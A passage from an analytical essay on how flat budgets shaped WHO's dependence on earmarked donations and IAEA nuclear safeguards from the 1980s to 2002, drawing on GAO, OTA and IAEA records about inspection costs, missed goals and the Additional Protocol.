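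The Assembly cut the planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that 2,507 staff had left by mid-March 2026 and that the cuts would reach nearly a quarter of the workforce by the middle of the year. The base budget was still 10% short. The fund that pays for the response in the first days of an outbreak held under $20 million, against a target of $100 million.

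Unpaid dues added to the effect of frozen ones. When less of the dues came in, the Secretariat relied more on highly earmarked gifts, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). Collection stood at 70%, with over $184 million unpaid for 2025. The United States probably owed most of that, since it had not paid its dues for 2024–25, which were roughly $130 million a year. Members agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues stays unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*.

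The next step, a 25% increase, comes before the Assembly in the same month. China resisted the last increase. It is now the largest payer of dues, and its gifts stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Germany, whose official led the reform, is cutting its spending on global health, but its WHO dues are still rising slightly, according to Sassmannshausen's *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (2026). The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in September that WHO was not in crisis and faced no new wave of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

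### How much did the freeze explain?

Rough arithmetic suggests that zero real growth would have reduced WHO's dependence on donors less than its advocates hope. Many global health scholars blame zero nominal growth for that dependence, and some have proposed going back to zero real growth. If dues had recovered the full 21% that the Secretariat thought it had lost by 1999, and had then kept up with inflation of 2% a year, they would have come to about $1.6 billion in 2020–21. With gifts unchanged, dues would have made up 18% of WHO's funding instead of 12%.

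Most of the fall in dues' share of funding from three-quarters came from the growth of voluntary contributions. Dues could have kept pace only by growing much faster than prices, which zero real growth ruled out from the beginning. The main question is therefore whether governments would have paid that money as dues instead.

Philanthropies supplied 17% of voluntary contributions in 2020, and they could not have given this money as dues because foundations are not members. Governments, the largest group of donors, evidently had the money and could have chosen to pay it as dues. But a state that pays more in dues leaves the spending to an Assembly in which it has one vote, and the large payers had formed the Geneva Group because they disliked that arrangement.

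Donors also kept earmarking most of their contributions when WHO asked them to change. Earmarked money made up 91% of voluntary contributions in 2010–11 and 89% in 2020–21. Higher dues would have given the Assembly more to spend on its own priorities, but they would probably not have made voluntary contributions more flexible.

The flat-budget policy therefore explains why WHO grew through money the Assembly did not control, while donor preference explains most of how much it grew and what the money paid for. The two causes are hard to separate completely, since many of the same governments held down the dues and earmarked their voluntary contributions.

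WHO could grow on earmarked money because donors could pay for almost any part of its work, including staff. The IAEA accepted American gifts for safeguards but paid its inspectors' salaries from the regular budget. A freeze on that budget left the inspectorate more independent of its donors but with fewer ways to keep up with its work.

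## The IAEA from 1985 to 1997: more nuclear material on a flat budget

The IAEA's members argued about safeguards funding before zero real growth became routine. In September 1980 the General Conference considered a 1981 budget that held the total flat in real terms but gave more to safeguards, nuclear safety and technical assistance, and less to most other programmes. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Nineteenth Meeting* (1980), Zaire's delegate complained that safeguards had once again taken "the lion's share" and said such a large increase contradicted the idea of a zero-growth budget. Pakistan's delegate said safeguards spending would rise by 15% while food and agriculture would lose 4.2%.

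The extra money for inspectors came largely at the expense of technical assistance, which many members had joined the IAEA to receive. Sudan's delegate noted that the regular budget would rise by about $8 million, of which technical assistance would get less than $0.5 million. Bangladesh's delegate pointed out that technical assistance depended mainly on voluntary contributions. Argentina and India argued that the IAEA was wasting money on inspections in states that already had nuclear weapons.

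The large contributors liked the budget because it moved money towards their priorities without raising the total. The American delegate wanted overall growth as close to zero as possible, with substantial increases for the priority programmes. Soviet-bloc delegates also welcomed a flat total, though the Byelorussian delegate thought safeguards needed more money because the number of inspections was rising. A year later, GAO's *Implementation of International Nuclear Safeguards* (1981) reported that the plants under inspection were becoming larger and more complex, and that the IAEA needed more technical, political and financial support.

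### The 1985 debate

By September 1985 safeguards were no longer favoured in the budget. According to the East German delegate, the draft budget for 1986 cut safeguards spending in real terms, which the delegate took as proof of how hard the Secretariat had worked to save money (IAEA, *Record of the Forty-First Meeting*, 1986).

Belgium's delegate thought it extremely important to apply zero real growth to every organization in the UN family. Because the Secretariat had found savings for 1986 so easily, he concluded that the agency must be carrying "dead wood" that members had been paying for all along. He also warned that the IAEA should never become a mere department of safeguards, so protecting inspection was not his reason for wanting a flat budget.

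The American delegate said that real growth in the safeguards budget had lagged well behind the "enormous growth" in nuclear material and plants, and that the IAEA was carrying out over 1,800 inspections a year at about 500 facilities. He also called the Secretariat's preliminary estimates for 1987 and 1988 unacceptable and asked for substantial cuts, but he did not reconcile this with his point about the lag. Belgium put the overall increase in those estimates at about 10%.

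Argentina, speaking for the Group of 77, opposed zero real growth and wanted members to set the budget according to the agency's needs. Most of the developing countries that agreed were thinking of promotional work. Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to the yearly increase in safeguards staff. The delegate from Iraq, where inspectors would uncover a secret nuclear weapons programme six years later, also opposed higher spending on safeguards and recommended more efficient inspections.

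The United States wanted more inspection within a smaller total budget, while the developing countries wanted a larger budget without more inspection. A flat budget for everything was the easiest compromise. Australia's delegate told the meeting that future conferences would have to approve real growth for safeguards, but they mostly did not. *IAEA General Conference deals with nuclear safety, environmental issues* reports, for example, that the 1989 conference adopted a budget of $162.8 million for 1990 with zero real growth. In *Zero-Real Growth Budgets and External Support*, Kessler (1989), a State Department official, wrote that efficiencies and cuts to low-priority work had let safeguards grow a little until the mid-1980s. After that the safeguards budget stopped growing in real terms, and he did not expect growth to resume.

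American officials wanted to keep the zero real growth rule but proposed that "real growth" should mean only spending beyond the agency's legal obligations. The cost of inspections under a new safeguards agreement or at a new plant would not count. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for Congress, found that Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France would not accept this reading. The office thought a zero-growth budget made "almost no sense" under these conditions, because the IAEA's existing duties did not shrink when it took on new ones.

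Members approved a modest increase for 1992. But the Soviet Union, which had been paying about 13% of the budget, had just broken up, and the IAEA received nothing from it that year, so the increase never materialized. By the end of 1994 Russia had paid its 1992 dues in full, but too late for the IAEA to spend the money on the 1992 inspections.

### GAO's figures

The best data on this period come from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). GAO staff interviewed IAEA officials and representatives of 13 member states, mostly in Vienna in late 1997, and analysed the agency's financial data from 1989, the last year before the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse. They converted the figures into 1997 dollars, adjusting for the IAEA's spending of about 83% of its regular budget in Austrian schillings. They could not independently verify the agency's data.

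The IAEA counts nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount needed to build a nuclear explosive device, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The table compares GAO's count of this material with its figures for safeguards spending, and the last row divides one by the other.

| | 1989 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending from the regular budget, $ million | 65.7 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
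| Spending from extrabudgetary contributions, $ million | 5.5 | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| Total spending, $ million | 71.3 | 88.4 | 92.2 |
| Material under safeguards, significant quantities | 52,413 | 94,294 | – |
| Spending per significant quantity | $1,360 | $937 | – |

From 1989 to 1996, the amount of nuclear material rose by 80%, or nearly 9% a year, while total spending rose by 24%. By the coverage formula, without any gain in efficiency, the IAEA's coverage would have fallen to 69% of its 1989 level by 1996. To keep coverage level, the IAEA had to become about 5% more efficient every year.

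GAO put the cost of safeguarding one significant quantity of nuclear material at $1,359 in 1989 and $978 in 1996, a fall of 28%. The 1996 figure seems to be a mistake, because it results from dividing 1997 spending by the 1996 amount of material. Using 1996 spending gives $937, a fall of 31%. Counting only the regular budget, the fall is 34%.

### How safeguards grew when the budget did not

GAO also found that the regular safeguards budget grew by an average of 2.28% a year in real terms from 1989 to 1997, although members were holding the IAEA to zero real growth. This was possible partly because the rule applied to the IAEA's regular budget as a whole, so safeguards could grow, as in 1980, if other parts of the budget shrank. The demand for balance limited that growth.

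The other reason is that GAO and the IAEA measured inflation differently. GAO used GDP deflators, which track prices across a whole economy. The IAEA used the previous year's price changes in its own purchases, plus the salary increases it expected. If IAEA salaries rose faster than Austrian prices in general, the IAEA counted the difference as inflation, while GAO counted it as real growth. The IAEA also used a fixed exchange rate. A State Department official told GAO that the IAEA's method therefore gave lower growth than GAO's.

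Salaries made up 58% of the direct cost of inspections in 1996. If pay had risen two percentage points a year faster than general prices (a hypothetical figure), that alone would have produced growth of about 1.2% a year by GAO's measure, over half of the 2.28%, without adding any inspectors. GAO's method is right for measuring how much more members were paying, but the IAEA's is probably better for measuring how much more inspection they were getting, and it gives a growth rate below 2.28%. However, counting its own pay rises as inflation also gives an agency little reason to hold them down.

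### The growth of American gifts

The zero-growth rule did not cover extrabudgetary contributions. Spending from them grew by about 10% a year in real terms, almost four times as fast as spending from the regular budget, and most of the new money came from the United States. The figures below are budgets in each year's dollars, so they differ slightly from the table above.

| | US share of the regular safeguards budget | Extrabudgetary contributions to safeguards, $ million | From the US, $ million | US share of the total safeguards budget |
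|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 28% | 3.8 | 2.1 | 29% |
| 1992 | 28% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 32% |
| 1995 | 28% | 14.0 | 11.8 | 37% |
| 1996 | 28% | 8.5 | 4.8 | 31% |
| 1997 | 28% | 19.5 | 17.0 | 39% |

The United States paid the same share of the dues throughout, so the rise from 29% to 39% came entirely from gifts. The rise was uneven. The American share was only 31% in 1996, then jumped the next year. Some of the jump may be due to bookkeeping, since the American fiscal year doesn't match the IAEA's calendar year and the agency could carry money over. In 1997 the IAEA had $19.8 million in extrabudgetary money for safeguards and spent only $10.7 million of it. Gifts paid for about 8% of safeguards spending in 1989 and 12% in 1997.

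These figures exclude in-kind help. American laboratories and agencies did about $16.5 million worth of work for IAEA safeguards in the 1997 fiscal year, including nearly all the analysis of the dust and soil samples that the IAEA was starting to collect. With dues and gifts included, the United States contributed about $55 million.

The gifts went mostly to equipment and expertise. In 1997 about $7 million paid for experts, field tests and studies, and another $7 million bought equipment, such as replacements for obsolete surveillance cameras. A further $1.4 million paid the IAEA to verify surplus material from the American weapons programme, which President Clinton had offered for inspection in 1993.

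Raising every member's dues would have cost the United States less than paying for safeguards through voluntary contributions. This was true even though any increase for safeguards had to come with an equal increase for technical cooperation or other work, which State Department officials told GAO would effectively double the cost. If safeguards had needed another $10 million a year, members would have had to add $20 million to the regular budget. The United States was assessed 25% to 28% of that budget, so it would have paid a little over $5 million, compared with $10 million if it had given the money voluntarily.

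The State Department had other reasons to prefer voluntary contributions. GAO recommended that it reconsider its support for zero real growth at the IAEA. The department agreed to do so but warned that an exception might weaken the American position on every other agency's budget. Congress was also trying to cap total assessed contributions, so an increase for the IAEA would have meant a cut elsewhere. GAO later reported that the executive branch had decided against an exemption after completing its review. Voluntary contributions also did not need the agreement of Japan, Germany or the Group of 77, but they did need an appropriation from Congress each year, which the IAEA could not count on.

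### Efficiency or thinner inspection

The IAEA attributed the falling cost per significant quantity to better inspection methods and technology, direct technical support from members, and closer cooperation with other inspectorates. Cooperation is the clearest case of a real saving. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had its own inspectors checking many of the same plants in the European Union as the IAEA. Under the New Partnership Approach, the two coordinated their visits and shared equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that this allowed the IAEA to halve its spending on inspections in Euratom states. The IAEA's head of safeguards told GAO that the approach had saved more than 1,500 person-days of inspection in EU countries without nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors worked a little over 8,000 person-days worldwide in 1993, so if the 1,500 is a yearly figure,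 it was between a sixth and a fifth of the total.

The IAEA probably lost little verification, because it gave up visits that largely duplicated Euratom's and kept the right to reach its own conclusions. But it could remove this duplication only once, and the saving depended on another inspectorate with its own budget, which most of the world did not have.

Thomas Shea's essay for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center describes how the safeguards department coped in what he calls the "long lean years". The department gave inspectors computers and had plant operators submit records in computer-readable form. It based more inspectors in regional offices so that they spent more of their time inspecting. It reduced or stopped optional inspections, such as those in states with nuclear weapons, much as Argentina and India had asked in 1980. It also changed its rules and procedures, either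 to get the same assurance in other ways or to require less.

The first two of these look like efficiency gains. Dropping optional inspections is a cut, though a sensible one if the aim is to stop new states from getting nuclear weapons. The rule changes are harder to judge, since some may have been improvements and others may have lowered the standard. They also make the usual measure of quality, how often the IAEA meets its own inspection goals, less reliable, because an agency can meet more of its goals by making them easier.

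Unit cost would have fallen somewhat even without greater efficiency or thinner inspection, because the number of significant quantities is a poor measure of inspection work. A power reactor adds to the total whenever it discharges spent fuel, which contains plutonium. That fuel can then stay in the same pond for years, watched by the same cameras, and a sealed container needs no new measurement while the seal is intact. This kind of growth costs little to inspect. Plants that handle plutonium as powder or solution need a great deal of inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate that fewer than a dozen plutonium plants would cost the IAEA $50 million a year in the 1990s, when its whole safeguards budget, for some 900 installations, was about $70 million.

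Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and several former Soviet republics came under full safeguards in these years, which also raised the IAEA's costs. It had to check as best it could that they had declared all the nuclear material they had ever produced. The agreement with Argentina and Brazil alone added more than $2 million a year. GAO attributed the 80% rise in material to these countries, to accumulation in civilian programmes and to the surplus American material, but did not say how much came from each. The IAEA's workload almost certainly grew by less than 80%, but the actual figure is unknown.

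### Missed goals

Inspection goals are the nearest thing to a measure of quality. The IAEA aimed to have a 90% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. The deadline for detection depended on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For separated plutonium it was one month, although the IAEA thought a state might need as little as a week. Missing a goal means that the IAEA did not do enough in time to be as sure as it intended, not that material has disappeared. A later inspection usually settled the matter.

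In 1979 the IAEA fully met only 27% of its goals, and 60% of those for material directly usable in weapons. By 1984 the figures were 53% and 71%. Attainment at major facilities, which is not quite comparable with the earlier figures, rose from 63% in 1986 to 81% in 1990. This is the best evidence for the defenders of flat budgets, because the share of goals met kept rising even though, by Kessler's account, the safeguards budget had stopped gaining purchasing power in the mid-1980s.

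Attainment at major facilities then fell to 69% in 1992. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that missed deadlines were due "at least in part" to money. Several other things changed in those two years, including the Soviet default and the arrival of new countries, so the drop cannot be attributed to the zero-growth rule alone. GAO's *Nuclear nonproliferation and safety* (1993) found that limits on budget growth were making it hard to fund safeguards, and that the problem could get worse as more plants came under inspection.

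In May 1997 the IAEA warned its members that it did not have the resources to keep meeting a growing workload. A State Department cable that June reported that the agency had not kept up with its workload on unirradiated direct-use material, meaning highly enriched uranium and plutonium that a state could use in weapons with little further processing. The IAEA said the main cause was failing cameras. It still concluded that nobody had diverted any material, but with less confidence.

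Cameras save inspectors work. While a camera covers a store of plutonium, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. If the camera fails, they have to establish the inventory again because nobody knows what happened in the meantime. An agency that puts off replacing its cameras therefore needs more inspection days later.

The IAEA expected to replace 300 to 400 obsolete surveillance systems over the next five years, but its head of safeguards said that it could not afford to do so without strong American support. Its plans for 1999 and 2000 relied on $27.6 million in gifts for equipment. Much of the equipment that made inspectors productive therefore depended on what the American government decided to give each year. A larger regular budget would have let the IAEA replace its cameras on a schedule, though it would not have prevented every failure, and the cameras' design may have been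 partly at fault.

Lack of money also affected how strict the goals were. The US Department of Energy said in 1994 that 4 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a weapon, half the IAEA's significant quantity, although the IAEA's figure includes an allowance for material lost in processing. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the extra inspection required was a major reason American officials were reluctant to press for a lower threshold. The office doubted that this inspection would have been the best use of new money. A table of goals met would not show any effect of the budget on the standard.

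At the time, outsiders had little chance of knowing whether the savings were genuine or came from thinner inspection. The IAEA published its budgets but restricted its yearly Safeguards Implementation Report, which covers how many goals the agency met and how its equipment performed. Governments arguing publicly for a flat budget could point to a falling unit cost, while anyone who suspected thinner inspection had to rely on leaks and official summaries. Judging by the evidence that came out, most of the late-1980s savings were probably genuine, but by the mid-1990s the IAEA was also losing some quality, at least in its coverage of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

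### What money would not have fixed in Iraq

The worst failure of safeguards in these years had little to do with the budget. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had built a large complex of secret plants to make material for nuclear weapons. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared facilities all along and had reported no violation.

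In practice, safeguards covered the material a state declared at the sites it declared. Iraq produced a small amount of plutonium at an inspected site, but its main effort was elsewhere. If members had doubled the safeguards budget in 1985, inspectors would mostly have visited the declared sites more often. The IAEA could request special inspections at undeclared sites, but it had never carried one out before the 1991 Gulf War, mainly because governments did not want such intrusions on their sovereignty. Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told a US Senate committee in 1981 that inspectors had to prepare themselves mentally to ignore signs of secret work next door to the reactor they were visiting. When inspectors found the Iraqi programme, they had powers from the UN Security Council that, as the IAEA described them, went far beyond ordinary safeguards agreements and included access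 to any place and any person.

Budgets had some influence on whether the IAEA looked for hidden nuclear plants. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that members had given the agency neither the political backing nor the means to do so. The IAEA also divided its effort largely by the amount of nuclear material in each country, so much of the safeguards budget went to Japan, Germany and Canada, which few people suspected of wanting a bomb. A flat budget left little for anything else. But even with more money, the IAEA would have lacked the information and permission to look elsewhere. Hans Blix, the Director General, later said that if states had reported their nuclear exports and imports to the IAEA, it would probably have asked Iraq for explanations and visits.

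After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, members wanted the IAEA to search for undeclared plants as well. In May 1997 its Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors wider access. That month the agency warned that it could not keep up with the work it already had.

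## The Additional Protocol and the demand for cost neutrality, 1995 to 2002

The IAEA's Board approved the search for undeclared plants in two stages. In 1995 it accepted measures the agency could take under its existing inspection agreements. In 1997 it approved the model Additional Protocol, which applies only in states that adopt it. Members wanted both, but expected the new system to cost no more to run than the old one.

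### What the IAEA had to add

The main new technique of 1995 was environmental sampling. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves traces on equipment and walls and in nearby air, water, plants and soil. Inspectors collect samples, and a laboratory checks them for signs of undeclared work. The IAEA also began testing remote monitoring, in which cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors send their data to Vienna without an inspector present. It planned more unannounced inspections. States also had to describe nuclear work they had done before their agreements began.

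A state that adopts an Additional Protocol must also report on its nuclear research, its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit such places, including suspect sites, at short notice and take samples. Sampling across whole regions would still need separate approval from the Board. According to GAO, by early 1998 the IAEA had taken samples at 64 facilities in 34 countries, and seven states without nuclear weapons had signed protocols.

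IAEA members expected that once the new measures were fully in place, savings on old inspections would bring yearly costs back to their earlier level, adjusted for inflation. This expectation became known as cost neutrality. Members did not expect the IAEA to recover its start-up costs.

The IAEA later chose 1997 as the reference year. Its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2000) put actual safeguards spending that year at about $95 million, compared with $82 million in the regular budget. Donors covered most of the difference. The IAEA could therefore achieve cost neutrality by this definition and still need about $13 million a year in donations. The reference level also left out large new projects, such as the reprocessing plant that Japan was building at Rokkasho.

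There was a sound technical reason to think a wider search could make some inspections cheaper. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but a state cannot use it in a weapon without a reprocessing plant to separate it. If the IAEA is confident that a state has no secret reprocessing plant, it can check the spent fuel less often, because anyone who stole the fuel would have nowhere to separate the plutonium. The IAEA calls the resulting mix of old and new measures integrated safeguards.

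### The 1996 plan

In May 1996 the Director General told the Board how the IAEA might reach cost neutrality. The new measures would cost about $34 million over six years from 1997, or between $5.3 million and $6.5 million a year. From 1999 the IAEA would cut interim inspections at nuclear power reactors, the visits between yearly checks of a reactor's whole inventory, by two-thirds. By 2002 the savings would cover the new costs.

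*Study on the Trend of IAEA Safeguards* (민, 김 and 이, 2001), a paper from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, gives inspection data for 1999 that allow a rough check of this plan. The IAEA inspected 151 light-water reactors, the most common type, that did not use plutonium fuel. Interim visits to them took 1,230 of the 10,190 person-days that inspectors spent at nuclear sites worldwide. Cutting those visits by two-thirds would have saved 820 person-days, or 8% of the total. If field inspections made up about three-quarters of safeguards costs, as 민, 김 and 이 assumed, the saving would have been about 6% of those costs, or $5 million a year on the 1997 regular budget.

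The plan nearly balanced on paper, and similar cuts at reactors that refuel while running, which need much more inspection, might have closed the gap. But the plan depended on almost every one of these reactors qualifying soon.

### Why the savings were uncertain

Remote monitoring was supposed to replace many visits. In 1995 the IAEA estimated that it could save $2.3 million a year at 79 sites in Canada, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan by cutting inspection effort there by two-thirds. The equipment would cost about $6.25 million to install and almost $1 million a year to run. The net saving would therefore be $1.3 million a year, and recovering the installation cost would take nearly five years. If the IAEA achieved only half the expected reduction, the net saving would be under $0.2 million a year and recovering the cost would take about 40 years.

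There were good reasons to expect less than the full reduction. An IAEA safeguards director told GAO that remote monitoring would save travel but might not reduce the number of inspectors much, because somebody had to analyse the data. The IAEA also thought it might need short-notice visits to check the equipment for tampering, and a failed camera would mean extra inspections. The case for unattended measuring equipment at reactors that refuel while running was much stronger. Installing it at eight sites would cost $1.35 million, and the IAEA hoped it would save $2.9 million a year.

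Analysing an environmental sample cost $2,700 to $4,000, depending on the method, and the IAEA had not decided how many samples it would take in routine inspections. The United States was paying for most of the analysis, so the regular budget did not yet show the full cost.

The new information needed staff too. The IAEA's head of concepts and planning for safeguards expected the agency to need more inspectors, both to deal with this information and because the amount of material was growing. The draft budget for 1999 and 2000 included five new inspectors for work under the protocol. It also assigned the equivalent of six staff to information analysis, but added no posts for them.

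The biggest uncertainty was when the IAEA could stop its old inspections. A clean sample shows only that inspectors found no trace of a secret plant, not that the country has none. Canada's representative thought the IAEA should start planning how to combine the two systems, then cut visits to power reactors and concentrate on plutonium and highly enriched uranium. American officials thought it unwise to drop working inspections in favour of unproven measures, and GAO agreed.

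The United States was therefore asking for new measures, for the old ones to continue until the new ones had proved effective, and for a flat regular budget. The IAEA could meet these demands only with money from outside the regular budget, most of which came from the United States.

The IAEA had no long-term plan with a total cost, a schedule and criteria for replacing old measures with new ones. GAO recommended that the Secretary of State ask for one. The head of safeguards replied that the IAEA would apply the protocol case by case, within whatever budget it had. American officials worried that, to save money, the Board might use a schedule to force the IAEA to drop old inspections before the new measures had proved effective. The American ambassador in Vienna thought it more important to get many states to ratify protocols early.

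The Geneva Group was also uneasy. While reviewing the draft budget for 1999 and 2000, its members asked why there was no cost estimate and how the IAEA could absorb the protocol's costs within existing resources. According to GAO, the Group had 14 members in 1998: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their questions were good, but these same governments were insisting on the budget rule that made the plan to absorb the costs necessary.

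### The one-for-one balance

In 1980 members had held the total flat and moved money into safeguards from other work. By the 1990s another convention prevented them from doing this again. Developing countries insisted that the IAEA keep funding for safeguards in balance with funding for technical cooperation, which supplies equipment, training and expert advice for the peaceful use of nuclear technology. In 1997 the IAEA spent about 30% of its resources on safeguards and 29% on technical assistance.

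The convention had a reasonable basis. The IAEA's statute makes it responsible for both safeguards and technical cooperation, and most of its members had no reactors to inspect. A poor state that accepted inspections and voted for the safeguards budget expected something in return. GAO found that the large donors paid for technical cooperation mainly to keep support for safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

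But requiring balance made it hard to increase safeguards funding under zero real growth. If the total budget could not rise, extra money for safeguards had to come from other programmes, and developing countries would not let it come from theirs. Even if the budget could grow, each extra dollar for safeguards had to be matched by one for other work.

Members discussed loosening the one-for-one rule. In November 1997 the Director General said that safeguards and technical cooperation did not have to match dollar for dollar, and that safeguards benefited developing countries too. In February 1998 some members of the Geneva Group wanted to end the rule. But several major donors had recently failed to pay their shares of the voluntary fund for technical cooperation, which gave developing countries a good reason to keep the rule.

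Mohamed ElBaradei, who had become Director General in December 1997, warned the Board about the budget on 8 June 1998. He was proposing a regular budget of $219.3 million for 1999, 0.1% less in real terms than the year before, and thought the IAEA was close to having few savings left to find. Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (1998) reprints his statement that new activities under zero real growth "will require some degree of programme cuts". He thought the same would be true of continuing existing activities under zero nominal growth. The 1999 programme already depended on about $35 million in voluntary contributions. ElBaradei had an interest in a larger budget, but his warning was consistent with the IAEA's own figures. The plan for cost neutrality required extra spending before it produced savings, and the regular budget had no room for that spending.

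### GAO's recommendation and the American reply

In July 1998 GAO recommended that the State Department reconsider both zero real growth at the IAEA and the one-for-one balance. GAO thought a larger regular budget would give safeguards steadier funding during the transition. The department agreed to reconsider, but objected that an exception might weaken its position at other organizations, that Congress wanted to cap total dues, and that the balance doubled the cost of any increase.

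The worry about precedent was partly justified, because most agencies can point to new tasks that their members have given them, and a vague exception would have led other agencies to ask for their own. But American officials already had a narrow exception to offer. Earlier in the decade, they had proposed that inspections required by treaty should not count as real growth. Later events also suggest that the danger was smaller than the department feared. Members raised the IAEA's budget in 2003, yet WHO's dues rose little over the next two decades. WHO is only one agency, but it was among the three on which Congress had just imposed a freeze.

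The cap on dues was a real constraint, but the sum was small. If members had put the full yearly cost of the 1996 plan into the regular budget, with an equal increase for other work, American dues would have risen by about $3 million. If voluntary contributions had funded the same measures, and the United States had supplied 87% of them, as it did for safeguards in 1997, it would have paid $4.6 million to $5.7 million.

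A cap meant to save American taxpayers money therefore favoured the more expensive way of paying. The State Department could not ignore the cap, because voluntary contributions came from separate appropriations and Congress had not offered to move the money. But this was a problem between the department and Congress and had little to do with the cost of inspection.

The balance between safeguards and technical cooperation was the hardest problem, because the United States could not end it alone. Donors could still have made a bargain easier by paying their full shares of the technical cooperation fund. The American review eventually ended without an exemption for the IAEA.

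### What integrated safeguards saved

The IAEA missed the schedule of the 1996 plan. It had told the Geneva Group that as many as 50 states with nuclear programmes would have adopted protocols by the end of 2000, and that remote monitoring would cover up to 100 sites. By mid-2000 the Board had approved protocols for 54 states, but only 14 were in force. Remote monitoring, which was supposed to save money, had not become routine by 1999, partly because of what the IAEA called "budgetary constraints". After a new analysis, the IAEA decided to install the equipment only where a study of the site showed that it would be cost-effective.

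Even after a protocol entered into force, the IAEA had to evaluate the state's whole nuclear programme, resolve any inconsistencies and conclude that there was no undeclared activity before it could cut inspections. Until then it did both the old work and the new. Reaching that conclusion has usually taken between four and ten years, so savings were never likely to begin in 1999. The first states came under integrated safeguards in 2001.

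The IAEA had to relax its inspection goals to make the savings possible. The 1996 estimates had left the deadlines for detecting a diversion unchanged. By 2000 the IAEA was proposing to extend the deadline for spent fuel from three months to twelve in states that qualified, and to replace quarterly visits to ordinary light-water reactors with a yearly inventory check and a few unannounced inspections. These changes are efficient if the IAEA is right that the state has no secret reprocessing plant, but otherwise it has both missed the plant and weakened the old check on spent fuel.

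The Korean researchers estimated how the costs and savings would compare over the following decade, as a share of safeguards spending at the time:

| Source of change | Effect on yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Analysing the new information | +10% or more |
| Environmental samples | +1.3% |
| Visits under the protocol | +0.2% to 0.5% |
| More reactors using plutonium fuel | +4% |
| Fewer visits to ordinary light-water reactors | −4% |
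| Net change | +11% or more |

The gap was about $8.8 million a year. The researchers expected a smaller saving than the 1996 plan because inspectors would still have to set up cameras and seals before each yearly check and remove or replace them afterwards. With one unannounced visit as well, each reactor would need four visits a year instead of six.

The 10% for analysis is the largest figure in the table and the least well supported. It rests on remarks by inspectors that preparing for the protocol had increased their work by 10% to 20%. But the conclusion does not depend much on it. Leaving aside the plutonium-fuelled reactors, which would have needed inspection anyway, the saving would have covered the cost of the protocol only if analysis had cost about 2% or less. Extending the same approach to reactors that refuel while running would have saved another 4%, raising that limit to about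 6%.

The savings in inspection time were roughly what the Korean researchers had predicted. Their figures imply about 520 fewer person-days a year at ordinary light-water reactors, and later estimates put the actual saving there at several hundred. In a 2018 study by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, almost all the participating states reported fewer IAEA missions under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA did not necessarily spend less, though, because much of the new work takes place at headquarters and is not included in person-days of inspection.

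Statistics for the years since 1980 also suggest that integrated safeguards reduced inspection effort. After allowing for other trends, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days of inspection a year, while each additional protocol in force was associated with more. The estimate of 176 is too large to be believable, because at that rate 58 states would have cancelled out all the inspection of 1999. Many of these numbers rose together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Integrated safeguards probably did reduce inspection effort, though the total still increased over the period.

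Nobody outside the IAEA can say whether the system ever became cost neutral. NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) found no evidence that anyone had systematically documented, analysed or reported the results of earlier safeguards efficiency measures. Member states had made savings the condition for strengthening inspection, but apparently never required an account of them.

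### The budget in 2002

By the early 2000s the IAEA treated cost neutrality as a distant aim. In 2000 it said only that savings should "at least partially offset" the new costs in the long run. Pierre Goldschmidt, the head of safeguards, said that one of the department's main challenges was to achieve cost neutrality without losing quality or credibility (Goldschmidt (2001), in *Strengthened Safeguards*). The IAEA also reported that the Director General had told the Board that safeguards must not be "compromised by financial constraint".

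The regular budget still stayed flat. *The Agency's Budget Update for 2003* (2002) proposed zero real growth, with safeguards falling by 0.2% before the price adjustment. In the detailed estimates, the IAEA raised the safeguards department's spending on handling and analysing samples by $711,000, or 36.5%. It cut safeguards training by 16.7%, computer support by 6.7%, and one division's inspections in states with protocols by 4%. Some of the cut in inspections may have been the saving members had hoped for. The cut in training is harder to defend, since the new system needed inspectors with broader skills.

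Members also paid for some things without raising the budget. They used part of the cash left over from 1999 to buy safeguards equipment for 2002. Other work went on the IAEA's list of unfunded core activities, which came to $23.6 million for 2003. The total rose to $32.9 million, about 13% of the regular budget for the agency's programmes, when the IAEA added the nuclear security work that it had decided, after the attacks of September 2001, to pay for from donations.

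The General Conference adopted the 2003 budget in September 2002, although the Secretariat had already told members of a "pressing need" for more money in the next two years. On 28 November, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2002), ElBaradei said that safeguards were underfunded in the regular budget by at least $20 million a year. The shortfall was almost a quarter of what the regular budget provided for safeguards. The 1996 plan had promised cost neutrality in that year. Without more money, he said, the IAEA could no longer guarantee credible safeguards.

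## The IAEA budget increases of 2003 and 2009

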